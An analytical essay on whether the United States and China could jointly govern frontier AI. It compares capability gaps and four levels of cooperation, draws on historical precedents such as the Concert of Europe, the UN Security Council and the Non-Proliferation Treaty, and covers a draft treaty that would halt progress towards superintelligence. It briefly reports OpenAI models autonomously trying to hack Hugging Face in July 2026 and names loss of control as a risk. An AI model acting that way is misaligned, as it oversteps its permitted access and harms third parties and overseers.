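# Can great powers jointly govern frontier AI despite divergent interests?

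## What joint government of frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. At the end of 2026, these are large models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and the two governments compete in trade, technology and arms. Under joint government, those two states, perhaps with a few others, would set common rules for these systems and keep to them while still competing. The idea has roots in international law. Gerry Simpson uses "legalised hegemony" to describe an order in which a few great powers hold special legal rights and duties that other states recognise.

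Joint government of frontier AI would be what international relations scholars call a regime, a set of rules, norms and procedures that states accept in one area of their relations. A regime may rest on a treaty with inspectors, or on little more than a habit of warning one another before a missile test. Either way, each state expects certain conduct from the others and has grounds to complain when they fall short.

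### An asset and a shared danger

States want frontier AI because they expect it to make them richer and stronger. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this. Investors have backed the optimists. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. AI already has military value, too. The US armed forces have used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran, and China has spent a decade building channels to transfer civilian AI to its army.

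The same governments also worry about AI. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (September 2026) described the US and China as racing to build stronger models while voicing growing concern about them. They fear three kinds of risk. The simplest is misuse, such as someone using a capable model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot reliably stop. A limited example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions. The third is accidental escalation, which can happen without misuse or loss of control. For example, an AI system might probe a rival's nuclear command network and the rival might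 mistake the probe for the start of an attack, leaving leaders only minutes to decide how to respond.

The powers share many fears about frontier AI, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes. It finds the same four worries in policy documents from very different political systems: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that escape prediction or control. It is credible that governments hold these fears, but the list mixes two kinds of danger. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything if a terrorist group builds a pathogen. States do use cyberattacks and propaganda against each other on purpose, so a government can sincerely fear AI-driven hacking and still want to be good at it. The commentary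 itself notes that government analysts have caught hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks.

### Who the great powers are

A great power is a state whose strength and standing give it a recognised say over the whole international order. A state's strength in AI does not always match its general standing, so deciding which states belong in any AI directorate would be awkward.

The United States and China qualify on both counts. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, and his figures support this, though they also show that the United States is far ahead. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15 per cent. China's strength is more in people. It trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though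 many of them then go to work in the United States.

Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but it has no leading AI laboratory, and Segal's survey of the AI powers omits it. Russia could matter a good deal to a rule about AI and nuclear weapons but very little to a cap on training. The European Union's influence, by contrast, comes from its large market and the AI Act, which puts special duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Firms that want European customers have to take the Act into account. The EU is not a state and has few notable models, and Segal places it among the middle powers, along with India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

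Whether great powers can jointly govern frontier AI depends mainly on the United States and China. In both countries, firms build the models and know them best, and Segal thinks the Chinese government controls its firms more tightly than the US government does.

### How far apart American and Chinese models are

The gap between the two leading AI powers matters because it indicates what each would give up by stopping development. Published estimates range from "effectively closed" to nine or ten months, and much of the variation comes from analysts measuring different things.

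One way to measure the gap between US and Chinese AI is to count how many months earlier a US model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the scale since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the best Chinese model up to then, was about eight months behind across five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. DeepSeek had claimed that the model roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI also claimed that the gap was widening, but it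 is an agency of one of the two rivals, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap held fairly steady. CAISI's eight-month estimate is less suspect than the trend it claimed, because the estimate is close to Epoch's average.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis appears in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap.

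A second source of confusion is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Many of the best are Chinese, so a figure about open models is easily mistaken for a figure about China. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country.

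The most careful recent study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones covers only cyber capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. They performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also considers the network results weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests.

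A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, did better but still trailed the leading US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 for the leading US models, which ran with their safeguards off. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. By November 2026, according to Barry's Epoch analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The analysis used a scale developed from earlier Epoch AI work, which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests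 of building exploits.

Percentage comparisons of current scores make China look much closer to the US. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Business Today (2026) in April, called the gap "effectively closed" because the best US model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on a test called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Yet on 27 November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A few weeks of progress cannot explain that difference. The tests probably differ in how widely they separate strong models, and Artificial Analysis had also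 just changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat relative to American ones. Tom's Hardware adds that the lag may grow to nine months, but this is a projection, and the article applies Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities to intelligence in general.

Months are the better unit here because a government considering a pause wants to know how long its lead would last. The evidence suggests that the US leads by roughly six to ten months overall. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar estimate of six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). These estimates cover only models that outsiders could test. Laboratories also hold models back, and the gap between the best unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

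A lead of that size is too short for Washington to govern the frontier alone for long, since a limit that bound only American firms might hold the frontier back for less than a year. The delay might be somewhat longer if Chinese progress depends on American models. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from those models, a practice known as distillation, though several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Washington could still think the lead worth keeping. Because the best Chinese models tend to be released with open weights, the lag is also roughly the time before a dangerous capability is available to anyone with enough computing power, in a model whose safeguards users can remove and which the developer cannot recall.

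### Four levels of cooperation

"Joint government" could mean anything from a telephone line between governments to a shared police force. Cooperation can be divided into four levels, from least to most demanding.

The lowest level is notification, in which each power tells the other about certain events and otherwise does as it likes. An incident hotline is the obvious example. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and started attacking networks in the other, the first government would call the second before anyone mistook the attack for a deliberate one. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as an incident. GCSP suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and serious losses of control, with a reporting window of about 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act already gives developers about that long to report incidents, but telling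 a rival government is harder because it means admitting a failure and perhaps revealing a capability.

A shared norm goes further, because each power agrees to restrain itself. The two might declare, for instance, that humans, not AI systems, will decide on major military action. Neither side can inspect the other's command centres, so each relies on the other's interest in keeping the rule and on whatever its own intelligence services can detect.

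A verified limit reduces how much the parties need to trust each other. They accept both a ceiling and verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to an agreement. In the standard example, a checked cap on training, no laboratory may train a model with more than a stated amount of compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems), and inspectors or instruments confirm compliance. Compute is a popular measure because people can count it, usually in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ FLOP, but for now these are parallel national rules that create no obligations between the two countries. GCSP sees 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as a possible international anchor.

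Training compute is also a rougher measure of capability than it looks. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot AI used about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much, to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi came out four months later and scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for Grok. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have applied to Grok but not to Kimi. This is presumably why GCSP wants to pair the compute figure with a test of what a model can do.

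Joint enforcement, the most demanding level, means that the powers act together against a violator. If a third state trained a model far above the agreed cap, for example, the United States and China could both cut off its supply of chips, which would be hard but is imaginable. It is much less clear what joint enforcement would mean if either of them were the violator.

Great powers may well be able to govern frontier AI jointly at one level but not at another, and success at a lower level proves little about the higher ones. GCSP argues that regimes for new technologies start with narrow risk reduction and grow from there, citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. That history is encouraging for hotlines and incident reports, but none of the three fields required a state to give up an advantage over its main rival, as a cap on training would. Evidence of cooperation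 on AI should therefore count only for the level at which the cooperation occurred. For example, a summit statement on human control of weapons is evidence about norms but provides almost none about inspections.

Joint government of frontier AI faces three objections, which are stronger at higher levels. First, the powers' interests diverge, so a limit that makes both safer may still burden one more than the other. Second, they hold rival views of international order and might refuse a common institution even when they fear the same thing. Third, nobody can enforce rules on a great power, so each can break an agreement when it would benefit from doing so.

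## The case for a great-power directorate

A directorate is a small group of leading states that jointly governs some area and holds special rights in it. The case for one rests on four premises. First, only a few states have the capability that needs governing. Second, those states share an interest in avoiding disaster, even while they compete. Third, a handful of governments can reach a bargain that almost two hundred could not. Fourth, nobody can compel a great power to join, so other states have to offer it an incentive, in practice a privileged place in the regime. If all four premises hold for frontier AI, rules agreed between the United States and China would cover most of the danger, while a treaty negotiated without them would cover very little.

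The argument is much older than AI. Statesmen applied it to armies after 1815, to collective security in 1945 and to nuclear weapons in 1968, and others can now examine the arrangements they built each time.

### Legalised hegemony

Any directorate has to accept sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their power. The UN Charter declares this principle, and the UN's members restated it in 1970. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, set out to explain why they restated a principle already in the Charter. Simpson (2004), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, described how a legal order founded on sovereign equality has still accommodated great powers.

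His definition of legalised hegemony, which he repeated in a later essay, *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, requires an elite of powerful states that treat one another as roughly equal. Minor powers must recognise the elite's superior status "as a political fact", and that recognition must give rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. A state that gets its way purely by threats would fail this test, because the others would be submitting to it without granting it any rights. A lone superpower would also fit badly, since it has no peers. The equality requirement could matter for AI, because the United States would have to treat China as an equal even though it is ahead.

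Simpson also divides sovereign equality into three kinds, which a directorate damages to different degrees. Formal equality is equality before the law. A small state can bring a claim against a large one, and a court will judge both by the same rules. Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand people, sued Australia over phosphate mining, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice agreed to hear the case. Legislative equality means that rules bind a state only if it has accepted them, and that its vote counts as much as any other state's. Existential equality is a state's right to exist and to choose its own form of government without outside interference.

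Legalised hegemony largely preserves formal equality. It reduces legislative equality the most, because the great powers write rules that bind other states, and it also reduces existential equality when they claim a say in how other states govern themselves. For example, if the United States and China agreed a cap on training and made third countries obey it, those countries would lose some legislative equality. If the two powers sold chips only to governments whose political systems they liked, the loss of equality would be much greater, and other countries would presumably resist more.

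Parfitt (2013), in *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns*, objects that this account misplaces the source of inequality by concentrating on the privileges that strong states write into law and leaving out territories that other states do not recognise. She argues that hierarchy arises earlier, in the terms on which a territory becomes a state at all. Britain, France and the other "original" states modelled the criteria for statehood on themselves. Most later entrants were admitted on condition that they reformed to match, and for them, she says, sovereign equality has permitted the outside intervention it was supposed to forbid. If she is right, the recognition that legalised hegemony depends on means less than it seems to, because many of the states that give it had little choice. Most countries would likewise enter an AI regime by accepting standards that others had already set.

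### What great powers are supposed to do

Privileges are easier to defend if the powers do something useful with them. In "The Great Powers and International Order", a chapter of *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued that great powers need more than front-rank military strength. They must also be roughly comparable in status, as members of a kind of club. Other states must recognise that they have special rights and duties, and their own leaders and peoples must believe it too.

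*The Anarchical Society* lists six things that great powers do for international order. In their relations with one another, they preserve the general balance of power, avoid or control crises, and limit wars. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is an example of crisis control. In dealing with other states, great powers may use their local dominance to keep order in their own regions, respect one another's spheres of influence, or act together. Joint action can take the form of a concert, in which they regularly consult, restrain one another and settle major questions together, or a condominium, which is closer to outright joint rule.

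Great powers may manage relations with one another well and relations with other states badly, because the two tasks need different kinds of consent. Morris, in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation*, explains this using the scholar Ian Clark's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. Relations among the great powers are horizontal, and coercion is of little use because the members are too strong to bully. They have to accept one another's standing, see some common interest and be willing to compromise. Relations with lesser states are vertical, and coercion is possible, but other foundations may last longer.

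Theorists disagree about what sustains the hierarchy between strong and weak states. Morris arranges their accounts along a spectrum. At one end, Kenneth Waltz argues that strong states manage international affairs because they can, and weak ones comply out of prudence. Inis Claude and Robert Jackson add that the strong must answer for what they do. David Lake describes a bargain in which subordinate states give up some freedom in return for an order that they value more. At the other end, Clark and Ian Hurd hold that hierarchy lasts only if subordinate states consider it legitimate.

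Bull thought that great powers could manage international society only if enough other states accepted their role. To keep that acceptance, they had to avoid causing conspicuous disorder, meet some demands for just change, and not spell out their privileges too fully. The last condition is awkward for anyone drafting a treaty. Bisley (2012), in *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, calls lesser states' consent "somewhat begrudging" but thinks they give it because the arrangement serves their interests. That seems more plausible than the German jurist Heinrich Triepel's idea, quoted by Simpson, that hegemony turns oppression into "joyful subordination".

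The British scholar Martin Wight, whom Bisley quotes, however, saw little evidence that great powers behave more responsibly than small ones. He suspected that they "wish to monopolize the right to create international conflict". Bull himself grew disenchanted, and by 1980 he was asking whether the United States and the Soviet Union had become "the great irresponsibles". The theory therefore sets conditions for a directorate but gives no assurance that it would carry out its duties. Only the historical record can show how often great powers have met those conditions.

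### The Concert of Europe

In March 1814, while still fighting Napoleon, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, a defensive alliance against his empire. Parfitt notes that Simpson considers the treaty the first legal expression of the idea of great powers. The victors settled Europe's borders at the Congress of Vienna in 1815, and that November the four allies promised to meet periodically to discuss their common interests. They let defeated France join them in 1818. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau credited the whole idea to the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh.

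The Concert had no secretariat, court or voting rule. It relied on two expectations, that no power would change the settlement on its own and that all of them would confer when a crisis threatened it. A government that ignored the others might face four rivals at once, while one that conferred could often get part of what it wanted without fighting. Britain, France and Russia settled Greek independence this way at a conference in London in February 1830. When the Belgians rose against their Dutch king later that year, all five powers met in London. They recognised Belgium and, after years of argument, guaranteed its neutrality.

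The first serious split came over revolutions. In 1820 rebels in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau in Silesia and declared that a state which changed its government by revolution and so threatened others would lose its place in the European alliance. They claimed the right to bring it back by force. Castlereagh refused to support this on Britain's behalf, arguing that the allies had united to protect a territorial settlement and had no general right to supervise other states' internal affairs. Austria sent an army into Naples in 1821 anyway. In Simpson's terms, the three eastern monarchies were attacking existential equality.

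The split narrowed the Concert without ending it. The grand congresses stopped after 1822, but the powers went on settling territorial questions, such as those over Greece and Belgium. They mostly stopped pretending to agree about how states should govern themselves. Rivals with incompatible politics could still run a limited regime, provided they kept those politics out of it.

The Crimean War was a worse failure. In 1853 Russia claimed a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire and occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube. Representatives of Austria, Britain, France and Prussia met in Vienna, as the Concert required, and drafted a compromise. The tsar accepted it, but the Ottoman government wanted changes, which the tsar then rejected. By March 1854 Britain and France were at war with Russia. Consultation failed because Russia thought the gains worth the risk and because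 the lesser state whose affairs the powers were settling would not accept their terms.

In *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, published by Project Syndicate in 2021, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, claimed that the Concert preserved peace for half a century. That is generous, because less than 39 years separate Waterloo from the British and French declarations of war on Russia, and exhaustion after two decades of fighting would have kept the powers quiet for some of that time without any conferences. Belgium is better evidence of the Concert's value than the long peace, because a specific crisis there might easily have led to war between France and its neighbours, and the powers dealt with it by meeting.

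### The Security Council

The founders of the United Nations deliberately drew on the Concert. Bisley writes that they blamed the failure of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, on its neglect of great-power management, which they believed had kept nineteenth-century Europe peaceful. The League's council had permanent seats for great powers, but almost any member could block a decision. The United States never joined, and Germany and Japan gave notice in 1933 that they were leaving.

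The wartime Allies at first meant to go much further towards rule by the strong. According to Morris, President Roosevelt's early idea was "peace by dictation", in which a few great powers would keep order without an international organisation to constrain them. Between 1941 and 1944, American, British and Soviet planners moved away from this idea as they came to believe, to varying degrees, that superior force and agreement among themselves would not be enough and that they also needed other states to recognise their leadership. This matters for the theory because the planners had every material reason to do without consent. They were about to win the largest war in history, and they still thought a formal organisation was worth having even though it would limit their own freedom.

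They proposed a Security Council with five permanent members: Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any decision that is not procedural now needs nine votes out of fifteen, and each of the five can veto it by voting against it. Members soon accepted that an abstention does not count as a veto. In return for the veto, the Council has the main responsibility for international peace, and all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. The five can also veto amendments to the Charter, so nobody can take away their privilege without their consent.

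Smaller states disliked this intensely when they met the great powers at San Francisco in April 1945. Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led an unsuccessful attempt to restrict the veto. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of the US delegation replied in effect by tearing up a draft of the charter. Bisley thinks the threat was real, because without a veto the US Senate would have rejected the organisation as it had the League. Simpson's chapter on the conference, *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, describes how legalised hegemony gained legitimacy there "despite the reluctance and anxieties of the weaker powers". Those powers did not change their minds, then or later. *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate* (Scott, 2007) follows Australia's part in arguments over the Council's membership and voting for sixty years after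 San Francisco.

No permanent member has left the UN, so the bargain has succeeded in keeping great powers inside an institution, but it has been much less effective as a way of governing. Bisley says the Council has rarely worked as its designers intended. During the Cold War, vetoes or the threat of them kept it out of most disputes in which Washington or Moscow had a stake, and the standing forces envisaged in the Charter were never created. The Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990 only because the Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained.

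The Council is most effective when its five permanent members all fear someone outside their own group. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Fifteen governments were legislating for more than 190. Few cases of legislative inequality are plainer, and most states went along with it. The resolution is also an encouraging precedent for rules against the misuse of AI by private groups. However, some states lack the money or the officials to enforce it, and some have barely tried.

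### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest of the three to the position of the United States and China because, unlike the Concert and the Council, it did not come out of a war that the great powers had won together. In August 1967, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, American and Soviet diplomats submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Both governments feared that more nuclear states would mean more ways for a war to start, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. States without nuclear weapons then pressed for something in return, and the final text, which opened for signature in July 1968, included promises to them.

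The treaty creates two classes of state. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. The five need not accept the same inspections, but they promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. All parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

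In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, so North Korea is the only state that joined it without the bomb and later built one. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason so few states have the bomb. American security guarantees gave allies such as Japan much less reason to build one, and in the 1970s American pressure stopped secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Bombs are also expensive and difficult to make. Still, a regime that gave five states a lasting privilege has held for more than half a century, with almost every country as a member.

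Enforcement against lesser states has been patchy. Iraq ran a large secret programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and outsiders understood its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency responded by seeking wider inspections, which states can refuse. All five permanent members of the Security Council voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and in 2015 they and Germany negotiated a deal with Iran that limited its uranium enrichment. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, so two states acting outside the regime took over enforcement that the directorate had once carried out jointly.

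In North Korea, detection worked but enforcement failed. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. They soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, but then suspended the decision. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the following January, relying on an article that allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions and repeatedly tightened them until 2017, by which time North Korea had carried out six tests. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and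 in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

The great powers knew about North Korea's nuclear programme for more than a decade before its first test. They did not stop it, partly because none of them would accept the risks. A military strike might have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul, and China feared North Korea's collapse more than its bomb. Later, as relations among the powers worsened, even the sanctions lost their support. A directorate's ability to enforce rules on others therefore depends on relations among its members, and a weak but determined state can sometimes wait until those relations worsen.

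The other half of the bargain is also in dispute. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of that reduction came from American and Soviet (later Russian) decisions and bilateral treaties at the end of the Cold War. China has been expanding its arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, but no conclusion is in sight. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Non-nuclear states have not left the older treaty in protest, but they have stopped believing that its privileged members will keep their side, which makes it harder to ask them for stricter inspections.

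### A new concert, and the case against it

Haass and Kupchan proposed reviving the oldest of these models in March 2021, days after American and Chinese diplomats quarrelled openly at a meeting in Alaska. They saw the quarrel as a reason for a concert because, in their account, the nineteenth-century one had worked without a dominant power and "amid ideological diversity". The new concert's members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together had roughly 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. Regional organisations such as the African Union would send delegations.

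The body Haass and Kupchan proposed would consult but not vote. It would have a headquarters and a permanent staff, so that senior representatives could talk continuously and in private. Members would try to agree on new rules and on responses to crises, and leave implementation to the UN and other existing bodies. Any member could still act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan saw this looseness as a strength, since governments speak more frankly when nobody is recording votes and are more likely to join something that cannot bind them.

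Bisley had made the most thorough case against a new concert nine years earlier. He argued that great-power management depends on social and political conditions that have not existed for over a hundred years. A small circle of aristocratic diplomats ran the original Concert when a few empires ruled much of the globe. Today's world has far more people and states, much denser links between them and a much wider range of threats, and he doubts that any small group can manage it. He also thinks privilege is harder to justify now, because large states in Asia, Africa and Latin America are gaining influence while the permanent seats on the Security Council still reflect the distribution of power in 1945. A concert of six would have the same problem, even with a more current membership.

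Haass and Kupchan can answer part of this. They included India and Japan, and their concert would barely reduce any state's legislative equality because it would issue no binding orders. But without binding orders it would hardly be legalised hegemony, and on AI it could deliver only notification and shared norms. It would have no inspectors, and a member with an advantage in AI could decide that its vital interests were at stake and carry on.

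Bisley's argument also has a weakness, at least when applied to a single technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has supplied some order, even though it dates from well inside the period when he thinks great-power management no longer could. He was writing about managing the whole international system, and a small group might fail at that but still control one kind of weapon. Frontier AI could be similarly narrow if only a few companies in two countries continue to lead it. If it spreads into everything and everyone can copy it, governing it will be more like managing the crowded, interconnected world he describes.

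Membership would be a problem in either case. Zala's *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* examines how great powers in the same period managed affairs when it was unclear who counted as one, and especially how they recognised each other. Europe's powers were at least able to agree, by 1818, to admit France. An AI directorate would have to decide whether to admit Russia and the European Union, whose weight in AI does not match their general standing. Excluding Russia might lead it to undermine the directorate, while admitting it would give a veto to a state with little AI development of its own to restrain.

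### How far the cases support the argument

The nuclear case best supports the premise that few actors hold the capability. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants and rare equipment, so controlling the material controls the weapon. Even so, nine states now have nuclear weapons, four more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. AI has as few leaders, but rivals catch up within months and often publish their models' weights. A directorate could not expect a fixed cutoff date, like the treaty's, to mean much two years later. It would have to control the spread of chips or model weights, or keep revising what its rules cover.

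All three cases support the premise of a shared interest in avoiding disaster, but in each case leaders had recent experience of the danger they were trying to prevent. In 1815 and 1945 the disaster had just happened, and the treaty of 1968 came less than six years after the Cuban missile crisis. AI has so far produced nothing comparable, though the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a small example of the danger. The shared interest may well exist already but be too weak to overcome rivalry until something worse happens.

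The record on small groups is more mixed than advocates suggest. Two governments wrote most of the nuclear treaty, and the Geneva conference probably would not have produced it without them. But five powers could not agree at Troppau, and the five vetoes on the Security Council have often caused the same paralysis as the League's many vetoes. Having fewer members makes it easier to reach a bargain when there are terms they would all accept, but it does not create such terms. A group of two also has no third member to break a tie or shame the one that refuses.

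The United Nations is the best evidence that privileged status persuades great powers to take part. With the veto, all of them joined and stayed, whereas the League of Nations lost several. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this claim, though advocates of a directorate rarely mention it. The treaty gave France and China privileged status from the start, yet both stayed out until 1992, and China denounced it as a superpower plot. Privilege may be necessary to bring a great power in, but it was not enough in those two cases. A government that sees a regime as its rival's project can refuse to join even when offered privileged status.

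Even if all four premises hold, they support great powers jointly restraining other states better than they support great powers restraining themselves. Resolution 1540, inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the early sanctions on North Korea all restrained other states. To limit their own missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated separate agreements, beginning in 1972, in which neither had any privilege over the other and each insisted on ways to check compliance. A training cap that bound the United States and China would resemble those agreements more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments would have to agree on it between themselves first, and privileged status in a directorate would help little in those negotiations because both would have it.

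## What a great-power regime for AI would look like

A search found no work that applies legalised hegemony, great-power management or a concert to AI by name. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for political scientists, recommends studying how great-power contests shape where and how governments regulate AI, which concerns rivalry more than joint rule. The concert that Haass and Kupchan proposed in Project Syndicate was for world politics in general.

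Two writers come closer without using the theory's terms. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, recalls in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* telling a 2019 forum in Beijing that China and the United States, as the two foremost AI nations, "bear significant governance responsibilities". Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance*, published by the Brookings Institution in Washington, says the two governments have a "special responsibility" to prevent military AI from harming civilians. Bull held that great powers have special rights as well as special duties, but in these passages Fu and Sisson mention only the duties. Fu also praises a Chinese initiative whose first principle is sovereign equality, which would be hard to reconcile with privileges for two states.

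Some detailed proposals for governing frontier AI include privileges. These proposals have the form of legalised hegemony, or something close to it, although they do not use the term.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The fullest of these proposals is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried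 enough to sign.

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council. The Council sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of a technical body for a four-year term, and can recall that person early. Its decisions need both members' agreement, and either member can veto what the technical body decides. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can invite other states to join its debates. Scher and colleagues leave open which of these states might later negotiate a seat.

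The rule on amendments gives the two powers their largest privilege. The Council proposes changes to the treaty, which take effect once the Council's members agree. Amending the UN Charter, by contrast, requires ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Under the draft, the United States and China could rewrite the obligations of France or Brazil without either country's consent. Those countries would keep almost nothing of what Simpson calls legislative equality except the right to withdraw, which the draft makes difficult to exercise.

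On paper, the two powers must obey the same limits as everyone else, unlike the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The main limit would be a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ reference point in some national rules. It would have prohibited the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, if Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute is right. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which have open weights, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

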